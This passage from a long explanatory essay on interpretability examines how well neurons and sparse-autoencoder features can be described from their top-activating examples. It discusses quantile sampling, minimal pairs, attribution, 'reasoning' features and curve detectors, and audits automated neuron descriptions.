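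A polysemantic unit needs more descriptions, a graded unit needs a broader one, and for a noisy unit it may be enough to ignore activations below some threshold. The top 20 passages can be identical in all three cases, so a researcher has to read some passages that activate the unit weakly to tell which case applies. It also helps to test whether the weak activations affect the model's output. If an activation of 3 on a football passage helps the model predict the next word, it isn't noise.

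### Checking a feature from bottom to top

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, and studied one SAE with 4,096 features most closely. They wanted to avoid focusing on the strongest examples, which they saw as a weakness of earlier work, including their own. They warn that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning until someone examines weaker activations.

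*Towards Monosemanticity* examines a few features whose subjects a computer program can recognise, which lets researchers check huge numbers of tokens without reading them. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. The share is 98% above an activation of 5, but only 25% where the feature is barely active. About three-quarters of the faintest responses are therefore to other text, although Arabic is still some 190 times as common among them as in the data as a whole.

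When Bricken and colleagues weighted each token by its activation, Arabic accounted for most of the feature's total, whereas ovens accounted for 14% of the invented unit's. They argue that strong activations matter most because, in a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation. For deeper models, their argument is looser. Ablating the feature also made the model worse at predicting Arabic, both where the feature was most active and where it was about half as active. "Arabic script" therefore describes the feature well far beyond its top ten examples, though it fails for activations near zero.

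The faint responses may not be inevitable. A second model, trained on the same data from a different random start, had a matching feature that was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1.

Sometimes weak responses show that the test is wrong. Another feature responds to DNA sequences. The researchers' program identified these as strings of the letters A, T, C and G. At low activations, the feature was often active where the program found no DNA. But in a grid of random examples from several activation levels, nearly all the disagreements involved real DNA sequences. The program was too strict to accept them, for example when the letters were in groups of three with spaces between them, so a simple count of disagreements would have made the feature look noisy.

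A list of top examples can hide much of what neurons encode. The SAE computes the Arabic feature from only the 512 neurons, so the neurons must jointly carry the information. Yet when Bricken and colleagues searched every neuron's top 20 examples for Arabic script, they found only one passage. Of that neuron's other 19 examples, 18 were in English and one was in Cyrillic. The neuron that best tracked the Arabic feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic is a small part of what activates it.

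Most features have subjects that a simple program can't recognise, so one of the researchers rated a sample by hand without knowing which units were features and which were neurons. The rater scored 412 slices of the activation range from 162 units, on a scale that ran to 14. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about the unit. For features, slices of stronger activation fitted the proposed meaning better than weaker ones. This was one person's judgment of a small sample, but features also did better than neurons in an automated test, in which Anthropic's Claude wrote descriptions and used them to predict activations across the whole range.

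### Sampling across the range

A researcher can get a fairer picture, without reading more text, by sampling by *quantile*. They sort the active passages by activation, divide the list into groups of equal size, and draw the same number from each group. For the invented unit, they could make ten groups of 2,000 and draw two passages from each. On average, nine of the 20 passages would be about football transfers, five about court judgments, five about error messages and only one about ovens, so the researcher would have little reason to call it an oven unit.

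Bricken and colleagues instead divided the range from zero to the maximum into 11 slices of equal width. For the oven unit, whose maximum is 9.4, each slice would be about 0.85 wide, and the top four would contain only ovens. At least four in every eleven examples would then be about ovens, compared with one in 20 under quantile sampling. Equal widths are better for seeing how a unit's meaning changes with strength, though quantiles give a better picture of a typical response. Cammarata notes that percentiles are more common today, probably because they are easier to think about, but is wary of applying any one standard to every neuron.

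A quantile sample represents more of what excites the unit than the top ten examples do, but not all of it. If a subject makes up 1% of the active passages, there is about an 80% chance that a sample of 20 will leave it out, even if it produces the strongest responses. It therefore makes sense to show the top ten and the quantile sample side by side. Like the top ten, the quantile sample depends on the corpus and can't reveal passages that fit the unit's description but don't activate it.

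It's also possible to compare whole distributions of activations instead of reading examples. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) do this to compare SAEs with the models they are meant to explain. Their score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance,

d(P,Q) = √( ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) )

where P and Q are the distributions of a unit's activations on texts about two concepts, M is the average of P and Q, and KL measures how far one distribution departs from another. With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

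For the invented unit, the distance between ovens and football would be high because the two subjects barely overlap in its activation range. The unit is polysemantic, since it responds to both, but its activation is still good evidence of which one a passage is about. A high distance therefore doesn't prove that a unit has a single meaning.

### Several descriptions for one unit

If a sample contains four unrelated subjects, a single phrase will describe it badly. An explainer might name the biggest group and ignore the rest, or give a vague description such as "text containing numbers", which also fits many passages that don't activate the unit. *NeuronScope* argues that methods which describe a neuron in one pass struggle when it responds to several distinct concepts. It instead uses a team of language-model agents to group the neuron's examples into clusters and describe each one, so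 the oven unit would end up with four short descriptions.

Clustering can't recover subjects that the sample leaves out. If the agents received only the top 20 passages, they would find one cluster, or perhaps divide the recipes into cakes and roasts. How finely to divide the passages is a matter of judgment, and it is easy to split a graded unit into separate meanings that are only degrees of the same thing. Each extra description also makes it easier to fit the examples already seen, so each one needs to be tested on new passages.

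In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) group a neuron's responses by how the network produces and uses them. For each response, they trace which earlier parts of the network drove the neuron and which later parts used its output, then cluster these small circuits into *modes*. Two passages that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. In the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, most neurons had one mode, or one whose causal effect was much larger than the others'. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado that had a rare mode for tornadoes.

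### The 2026 dispute over neurons

This result is part of a wider argument about whether researchers were right to give up on neurons. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who also contributed to the work on modes, thinks they weren't. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* do a single main job, though many also respond to a few closely connected things. Another 7% or so do two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

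A neuron has two poles because its activation can be negative. In many current language models, a neuron computes

activation = SiLU(g) × u

where g and u are two weighted sums of the neuron's inputs, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU that stays close to zero when g is well below zero. When g is large, the neuron's "gate" is open, and the sign of u decides whether the activation is strongly positive or strongly negative. The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector to the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. A negative activation therefore pushes the model in the opposite direction from a positive one. The usual list of top-activating examples, sorted from the highest value down, shows only the positive pole.

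A neuron's two poles have opposite effects, so it makes sense to describe them separately. But if 90% of poles have one main function, it doesn't follow that 90% of neurons do. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole, and many of those could still have a different function at each.

The estimate also depends on how far down the range the auditor looks, as Cammarata acknowledges. The invented unit is a clean detector of oven temperatures at a threshold of 6, but at a threshold of 1 it responds to four unrelated things. In Cammarata's experience, lowering the threshold mostly brings in related things, as with the Titanic and steam engines. Cammarata puts the share of neurons that aren't arbitrary mixtures at about 97% in smaller samples judged on strong activations. If that is right, units like the invented one are rare. The median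 score of 0 in *Towards Monosemanticity* doesn't refute this, because it came from a tiny model and from samples spread across the whole range.

What counts as "related" matters just as much. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" during training, and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This history explains why the inputs share a neuron. But enough small steps can connect almost any two inputs, and someone trying to predict when the neuron will respond still needs to know about both the letters and the phrase. In other cases, auditors looked in the wrong place. Some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", but the auditing tool covered only the preceding text.

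The 90% figure depends so much on an activation threshold that it seems to rest largely on what excites each neuron, and therefore on example inputs. Tigges and colleagues instead tested how removing weaker activations affects a model's predictions. Their model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks. On each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss, which measures how bad its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. They also found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

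This is a good reason to care more about strong responses than weak ones, but it doesn't justify relying on the top ten examples alone. The oven unit is active on only 2% of passages, so if we count by passage, everything in its table lies above the 97th percentile, even the error message with the weakest response. The top 3% of a large corpus is a very large and possibly varied collection, and 20 examples from the very top may not resemble the rest of it.

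The sparsity result also looks less striking in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even for the model that Goodfire tested, the share was about 18% once inneratom-ai included an always-on expert that the original test had left alone. A study of the 90% claim itself is still to come. Another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so the choice of test data matters here too.

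People also disagree about why neurons respond to several things. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still treat neurons as polysemantic and models as relying on superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

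Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues show this with a model that has one neuron, which is either on or off. The model's inputs come from four equally common situations, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron is on in only one situation, the model predicts that token correctly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in two situations, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Because this loss is lower, training would favour the neuron with two meanings.

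In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, research done at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. They test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and for the evangelist, though it looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs. The neuron's activations are negative in these cases, and an automated description of when it is active doesn't mention John.

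In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure depends much less on example inputs than the 90% figure does, though someone still has to decide which concepts are unrelated. The two figures also measure different things. A neuron can be active on unrelated inputs and still make one coherent contribution each time, so the finding is consistent with the confusing lists of examples that made people give up on interpreting neurons.

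Top examples are still useful in practice. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers chose neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and an interpretation of what each neuron adds to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

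## Which part of an example causes the response

Even with examples from a unit's whole activation range and from several datasets, a researcher has to work out which part of each passage or picture the unit responds to. If a unit is active on a thousand photographs of dogs' faces, it might detect the whole face or only the eyes. More photographs won't help much, because dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces. This is *confounding*, where two things occur together so reliably that researchers can't tell from natural examples which one matters.

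Imagine four units that are active under different conditions:

| Picture | Needs eyes | Needs a face | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face with eyes | active | active | active | active |
| Neither | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| Eyes without a face | active | silent | silent | active |
| Face without eyes | silent | active | silent | active |

The four units behave identically on the first two kinds of picture, which make up almost all of any ordinary dataset. They differ only on the last two kinds, so researchers have to find or make such pictures to tell the units apart.

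Sometimes the dataset contains examples that rule out a wrong description. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. They often respond at the edge of an object, where a sharp foreground meets a blurred background, so their examples could easily suggest that they detect object boundaries. But they also respond where the level of detail changes without a boundary.

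In text, an idea is often confounded with the words people use to express it. Someone working through a problem tends to write "wait", "first" and "let's", so a feature that responds to any of these words will have top examples full of reasoning.

### Changing one thing at a time

The remedy is to change one element of an input, keep the rest, and see whether the activation changes. Linguists call two sentences that differ in a single respect a *minimal pair*. Making both of the edits mentioned earlier to the first oven passage, separately and together, might give these activations:

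| | With "180 degrees" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Oven temperature | Preheat the oven to 180 degrees: 9.4 | Preheat the oven to gas mark 4: 0.2 |
| Something else | Rotate the oven by 180 degrees: 9.0 | Rotate the oven by half a turn: 0.1 |

Moving across a row changes the words but keeps roughly the same meaning, and lowers the activation by 9.2 in the first row and 8.9 in the second. Moving down the first column changes the meaning but keeps the phrase, and lowers it by only 0.4. The phrase therefore causes nearly all of the response, and "oven temperatures" is the wrong description.

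We still can't conclude that the phrase is enough to activate the unit, because all four versions contain "oven". The unit might respond only when both are present. "Rotate the wheel by 180 degrees" would test that. Changing one element at a time can also miss a cause. If either "oven" or "degrees" is enough to activate a unit, removing either one alone has no effect, and we might wrongly conclude that neither matters. An edit also often changes more than intended. For example, "gas mark 4" is rarer than "180 degrees" and mostly British. It's safer to make the same change in several ways.

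In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used pairs like these to test a feature in MedGemma 4B, a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. The feature seemed to respond to formal clinical language, but it could have been responding just to the word "evidence". Its activation was 342 for "Is there radiographic evidence of X?", where X is a medical finding, and only 68 for "Any evidence of X here?", although both contain the word. It was 312 for "Is cardiomegaly present?" and 23 for "Big heart?", neither of which contains it.

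These results rule out a simple detector of the word "evidence". Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the feature responds to formality and not to vocabulary, but this slightly overstates what the results show. Every high-activation question they print starts with "Is", and no low-activation question does, so the feature may be responding to that word instead. A formal question with a different opening, such as "Does this radiograph demonstrate cardiomegaly?", would separate the two explanations.

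Researchers can search for some comparisons instead of writing them all. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* proposes looking for sentences that closely resemble a feature's examples but don't activate the feature. These are a harder test of a description than random sentences, which differ from the examples in almost every way.

### The active patch may not be the cause

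Interfaces for studying image models often highlight the part of a picture where a feature is most active, such as the eyes in a picture of a face. But the highlighted part may not be what caused the response. Many current image models are transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and compute a separate list of activations for each one. At every layer, a mechanism called attention passes information between patches, so by the later layers the activations at a patch of floor can reflect something on the other side of the picture.

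Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, give examples from CLIP ViT-L/14, an image model for which they trained an SAE on each layer. One feature seemed to be about despair and depended on spilled pills together with a frowning face, but the patches that most activated it were in the background. Another feature, for a "roaring face", depended on eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth, although it looked as if it might detect only open mouths.

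To find what drives a feature, Han and colleagues use *attribution*, which scores each patch of the original picture by how much it contributes to the feature's activation. The method that worked best, AttnLRP, starts from the activation and goes backwards through the network, dividing the credit among the inputs at each step.

Attribution scores are only estimates, so the researchers checked them with an insertion test. They started with a blank image and restored patches of the original one by one, from the highest score to the lowest, while measuring how quickly the feature's activation recovered. Then they repeated the test, starting with the patches where the feature was most active. Suppose a feature's activation is 10 on the full image and four patches are responsible. If a ranking puts those four first, the activation will reach 10 almost immediately. If it puts the background first,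 the activation will stay low until the right patches are added. Both rankings end with the same complete image, so a larger area under the activation curve means that the ranking placed the important patches earlier.

Attribution did much better than activation across the layers, and AttnLRP beat the three other attribution methods Han and colleagues tried. The improvement was modest for features that were already most active on the relevant object, as most features seem to be. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features at each layer and found few before layer 9 whose location was misleading. The share of misleading features peaked at about 14% at layer 22. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

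The insertion test has limits as well. A mostly blank picture is unlike anything the model usually receives, and restoring patches shows which ones are enough to activate a feature, not which ones it needs. To show that the despair feature needs the frown, it would be better to cover the face and leave the pills. (Researchers have also asked people to predict the effect of covering part of a picture.)

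Language models use attention too, so the same warning applies to highlighted words. The oven unit is most active on "degrees", but the activations at that word can also contain information about the earlier words "Preheat the oven".

### Do features for reasoning respond to reasoning?

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers have looked for the features that produce this reasoning. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, observed that these models consistently use words associated with human reasoning, and looked for features that are selectively active on those words. Others compare a feature's activation on reasoning with its activation on ordinary text. Both approaches are open to confounding, because either would select a feature that only detects the word "wait".

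George Ma and colleagues tested such features in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They took 1,000 texts containing written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary texts from The Pile, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by

d = (average on reasoning − average on other text) / s

where s is the pooled standard deviation, a measure of how much the activations vary within the two groups. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates for each combination of model, layer and dataset.

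Next, they found the tokens that most strongly activated each candidate and inserted a few of them into 500 ordinary texts. They put three tokens at the front, scattered them through the text or used them to replace other words, and also tried short phrases. For each feature they kept whichever of eight methods had the largest effect, again measured by d. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. This table pools their results over layers and datasets:

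| Model | Large effect | At least a small effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 75% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7% | 44% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 50% |

Keeping the best of eight methods makes finding an effect more likely. But with 500 texts in each group, the random error in d is only about 0.06, so few features would reach 0.2 by chance. A bigger concern is that a small effect may not matter much, since a feature can respond slightly to "wait" and much more to reasoning. Large effects are stronger evidence against the label, and they were common in four of the models and rare in the two older Gemma models.

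In one Gemma 3 12B configuration, the inserted tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost as high as the 558 for real reasoning. But a few features with very large activations dominate that average. The median rose from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning.

Many features had barely responded to inserted tokens, and Ma and colleagues gave up to 20 of these per configuration a harder test. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, guessed what each feature detected, then wrote two kinds of text to test whether the feature tracked reasoning. Some texts contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and others paraphrased the feature's top examples but should not activate it. A text without reasoning counted if it reached half of the feature's maximum activation, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5%. None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments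 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and neither did any of another 117 in the Llama and Gemma 2 models.

One feature, for example, was active on explanations of how an AI system captions images and on directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple. Both used the pattern "to do this, first you need to". Another was active on arithmetic broken into steps, and equally on instructions for wrapping china "separately" and "individually".

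These counterexamples are convincing evidence against some labels, but the result of zero out of 365 may reflect the standard as much as the features. Wrapping china step by step involves a plan, and some people would call planning a kind of reasoning. Some of the paraphrases also seem to leave out the reasoning. In one top example, a writer considers which areas of AI are getting the most attention, while the paraphrase only states that generative AI is advancing quickly. A feature that tracked reasoning perfectly should not activate on that paraphrase. It would help to know how many features with undisputed meanings could survive the same search, since a determined adversary can find a few mistakes in almost any detector.

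### Why an SAE might prefer the cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect SAEs to pick up the words that go with reasoning. They represent the model's activations on a reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is a fixed direction for a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, which varies from text to text and is spread over many directions. In the simplified version they analyse, the SAE's penalty on activity reduces the size of every component by a fixed amount and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

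Suppose the model represents the cue and the rest equally strongly, with a = b = 1, and the rest is spread over 100 directions, so each of its components has a typical size of about 0.1. If the SAE's penalty subtracts 0.2 from the size of each component, the cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. Most of the other components fall to zero, and the rest keeps only about 1% of its squared size.

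As Ma and colleagues acknowledge, this models one idealised step rather than how SAEs train. They also accept that a feature might respond to a mixture of cue and reasoning, or that a model might spread reasoning over many features. Their results are evidence against labelling single features as reasoning features, but they don't suggest that the model fails to represent reasoning.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a "Mean-Chunk" SAE, which encodes the average activations over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens instead of one token at a time. Averaging makes any single word less important. The paper illustrates the goal with a minimal pair for backtracking, where someone gives up on one approach and tries another. In the first example, a traveller finds the road blocked and goes back to try a different route, which is backtracking even though the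 word "wait" never appears. The second example, "Please wait by the entrance", contains the word but doesn't describe backtracking.

They chose features using one set of texts and tested them on rewritten versions of other texts. When the rewriting removed the verbal cues but kept the backtracking, the Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of passages, while the features from two ordinary, token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. All of these features came from the same layer of the same model, so that layer contained information about the backtracking that the token-level SAEs had failed to isolate in one feature. However, one of the token-level SAEs did best on the original texts, which contained the cues.

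The insertion test is also harder to interpret if a cue word can itself put a model into a state typical of reasoning, as *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) suggests. The paper compared a model's internal states with its states on known texts and counted how many of the closest matches came from written-out reasoning. The share was 92% at an opening cue and 59% without one, and a smaller difference remained about 1,000 tokens later. Which word works as a cue seems to be an accident of training, since replacing "Okay" with "Chicken" in the data raised accuracy with "Chicken" as the cue from 2% to 37.5%.

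If inserting "Okay" activates a feature, the feature may detect the word itself or a state that the word has caused. In the second case, the label "reasoning" would be partly right. Checking whether the feature stays active after the word has passed should distinguish the two. Ma and colleagues used only the highest activation in each text, which can't show this. The explanation also probably doesn't cover every case, because the same cue had no clear effect when the researchers inserted it at the fourth paragraph.

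The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that intervening on some of these features can change a model's reasoning, but that insertion and paraphrase tests can still cast doubt on the features' labels. Both findings can hold, because making a model write "wait" more often may well change what it does next, whether or not the feature represents anything more than the word.

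### How the curve detectors held up

The most thoroughly tested interpretation of individual units is much older. It concerns InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Nobody trained it to detect curves, yet some of its neurons seem to respond to curved lines, each at its own orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) focuses on ten of these neurons in one layer, especially one called 3b:379.

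Many of the pictures that most strongly activate neuron 3b:379 show clocks. The neuron could therefore be a clock detector, and looking at more clocks would never rule that out. To test this, Cammarata and colleagues used the neuron's weights to calculate how much each neuron in the layer below contributed to its activation, and drew a picture of what those neurons were detecting. The drawing showed the curved lines in the photographs.

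They also drew artificial curves, which contain no clocks, and varied the orientation and radius. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. The neuron responded to a wide range of radii but only a narrow range of orientations, and colour made little difference. To test whether it responds to any shape with the right orientation, they tried sharp angles. The response to these was weaker, but it grew steadily as they rounded an angle into a curve.

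Other tests used real photographs. Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing the activations. The strongest activations occurred on photographs with clear curves. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation gradually faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) adds evidence that doesn't depend on inputs. The weights leading into the neurons form an understandable procedure for detecting curves, built mainly from simpler line and curve detectors. Later neurons use the results to detect circles and spirals. The team then followed the same procedure to set the weights of a small network by hand. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the neurons in this network approximate the original ones across a range of curve radii and orientations.

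Agreement among these tests is much better evidence than another hundred photographs, because the tests would go wrong for different reasons. A hundred photographs with clocks in them share the same flaw, so they provide little more evidence than one. Rotating them doesn't remove the clocks. Artificial curves avoid that problem but are unlike the pictures the network normally processes. Reading the weights avoids both problems, but researchers may overlook the effect of many small weights. If the curve interpretation is wrong, and each of three tests independently has a one in five chance of supporting it anyway, all three will mislead us only once in 125 times. In practice the errors won't be fully independent, because the same people designed the tests with curves in mind.

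Clear and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of 3b:379's total activation in the hand-sorted sample. Cammarata and colleagues explain the rest as labelling mistakes and misfires, partly because attribution revealed faint curves in many pictures that Cammarata had marked as having none. They may be right, but this explanation uses the neuron to correct the labels that were supposed to test it. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could also shift the activation by several standard deviations. Olah and colleagues accept that something else might also activate the neurons, but argue that it would have to be rare or weak.

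Later researchers have reused the drawn curves. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found SAE features that closely match the known neurons, and others that respond to orientations no neuron covered. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) found a single group of directions that stays active for curves at every orientation and encodes the angle within the group. On that view, the neurons do respond to curves, but each is part of one larger representation, and studying them separately hides how the parts fit together.

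## How well descriptions written from examples hold up

Few units have been studied as closely as the ten curve detectors that Cammarata and colleagues examined. Most have only a description that a language model wrote from a handful of examples. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) made this practice common. The project, which began with an idea of Cammarata's, used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL and then to help grade the descriptions.

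### Describing, simulating and scoring

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how GPT-4 was used to write descriptions of neurons from examples. Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that most strongly activated each neuron. GPT-4 read these as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and wrote a short description. The researchers also tried giving it random texts, but the top examples worked better.

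To grade the description, they gave it to a "simulator", which was also GPT-4, together with a text. The simulator had to guess the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10, without seeing the true values. The description's score is the correlation between the guesses s and the true activations a:

r = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

Here s̄ and ā are averages over all the tokens. For the invented oven unit, the first six tokens of one passage might look like this:

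| | Preheat | the | oven | to | 180 | degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Simulated from "oven temperatures" | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 8 |

The guesses for "oven" and "180" are three times too high, but the correlation is still 0.85 because both rows are near zero in the same places and peak at the same word.

The score also depends on which texts the simulator receives. Most neurons don't activate on most random texts, which leaves little to correlate. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported a score based on a mixture of top-activating and random texts. According to OpenAI's post about the project, over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a score of at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models, and people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

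OpenAI wrote that a score of 0.8 means that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", and warned that even a high-scoring description could do badly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, list eleven studies that use the score, including the original, and call it the most widespread kind of automatic evaluation. They object that it relies on another opaque model, so a high score could reflect a good description or just a simulator that is good at spotting patterns.

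### A high score for a description that is half wrong

Huang and colleagues found a more basic problem. They describe a score based on ten texts, five of them top-activating and five random. Suppose a neuron is active on "2000" and nothing else, and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The top five texts all contain "2000", so the simulator correctly predicts a strong response. On a random text that mentions neither year, it correctly predicts silence. The mistake can only affect the score if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a share n of the corpus does, the probability of that is

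1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the probability is about 0.5%. In the other 99.5% of cases, the description could get a perfect score even though the neuron ignores one of the two years the description names.

Texts about 2000 often mention 2001 too, so the top five would probably expose this mistake more often than the formula suggests. The argument works better for things that rarely appear together. A neuron that is active only on "Lisbon" could get a high score for "European capitals", since its top texts might not mention any other capital.

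The score can miss responses that the description doesn't explain in the same way. Out of a million passages, the invented oven unit is active on 19,000 about football, court judgments and error messages. Five random passages have a 9% chance of including any of these. The other 91% of the time, "oven temperatures" could get an excellent score even though the unit is mostly active on something else. Replacing the simulator with people doesn't help if they judge the same texts. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) notes that evaluations by paid volunteers typically use only the inputs with the highest activations, and calls the results unreliable.

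### An audit of 300 descriptions

Huang and colleagues designed a test to catch both kinds of error. They picked 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 with a score of at least 0.8. To look for misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and write a sentence around each one. About half of the sentences for "the years 2000 and 2001" would contain "2001", which would make the mistake obvious. They looked for unexplained responses by searching a large corpus for strings on which the neuron was active and asking GPT-3.5 whether each string fitted the description. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid.

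The descriptions in the top 0.6% by GPT-4's own grading had a reported precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Both measures treat a description as a prediction of when the neuron activates. A precision of 0.64 means that 36% of the strings that fit a description did not activate the neuron. A recall of 0.50 means that half of the strings that activated the neuron did not fit its description.

The audit counted any activation above zero as a response. This threshold reduces the number of misses but increases the number of unexplained responses, many of which may have been weak. The 50% also depends on which strings the search found, so it doesn't measure how much of the neuron's activity in ordinary text the description leaves out.

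Huang and colleagues combined the two measures into F1, their harmonic mean, which averaged 0.56, compared with zero when they paired neurons with descriptions at random. But among these 300 neurons, F1 had a correlation of about −0.1 with the original score, which is hard to distinguish from no relationship in a sample this size. The neurons all had original scores between 0.8 and 1, so the score may still separate good descriptions from terrible ones. Within that range, a researcher who picks descriptions that score 0.95 over ones that score 0.85 probably gains nothing.

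A description can miss that a neuron also responds to the opposite of what it describes. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences in which "negligible" became "drastic" and "minor" became "major", and the neuron was about as active on the big changes as on the small ones. It may respond to the size of a change, whether large or small. They inspected 100 descriptions that left some responses unexplained, and at least six had this problem.

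Another neuron's description was "days of the week". The neuron was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it failed to respond to included some that didn't follow "on". GPT-4 caused both kinds of error by leaving the preposition out of the description. Most unexplained responses had no such connection to the neuron's description, though they often formed a coherent group of their own, as we would expect if the neurons were polysemantic. Covering them would require a second description.

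Some descriptions are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of those from the original project contain the phrase "related to". It is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers mozzarella or lasagne, or whether "years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" predicts a response to 1994. Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests, but anyone who uses the description has to decide whether they count. They suggest that a programming language might be a better medium than English. Descriptions of form, such as spelling patterns, had fewer misses than the rest (22% compared with 38%).

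### Using descriptions to choose neurons

A description could be a little inaccurate and still lead a researcher to the right part of the model. Huang and colleagues tested this with patching, as in the earlier example where copying a year from one prompt changes the answer to another. About 80,000 of the descriptions mention numbers, verbs, places or one of a few other common concepts. For each concept, the researchers wrote two tasks that GPT-2 XL could do, such as completing "The capital of Canada is". They made 256 pairs of prompts per task, copied the activations of a group of neurons from one prompt into the other, and counted how often the model's answer changed to match the first prompt. If the group contains the right neurons, copying from the prompt about Canada into one about France should produce "Ottawa".

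They chose each group of neurons in one of three ways: by the scores of descriptions that name the concept, at random, or by activation. To choose by activation, they looked for neurons that were highly active on, say, place names and much less active on the other tokens in the test prompts. The groups ranged from 1% of the neurons to all of them.

On most tasks, choosing neurons by description worked about as well as choosing them at random. For numbers, it did better than random but still far worse than choosing by activation, which was by far the best method overall. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best matched a concept by activation accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task where patching a single neuron changed the answer as predicted.

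The best method also relied on what activates the neurons, so what activates a neuron can still be a guide to what it does. That method had the advantage of using the test prompts themselves, whereas the descriptions were based on other texts. Still, the comparison suggests that the activations contained much of the useful information, and that it was lost when GPT-4 turned 20 examples into a phrase.

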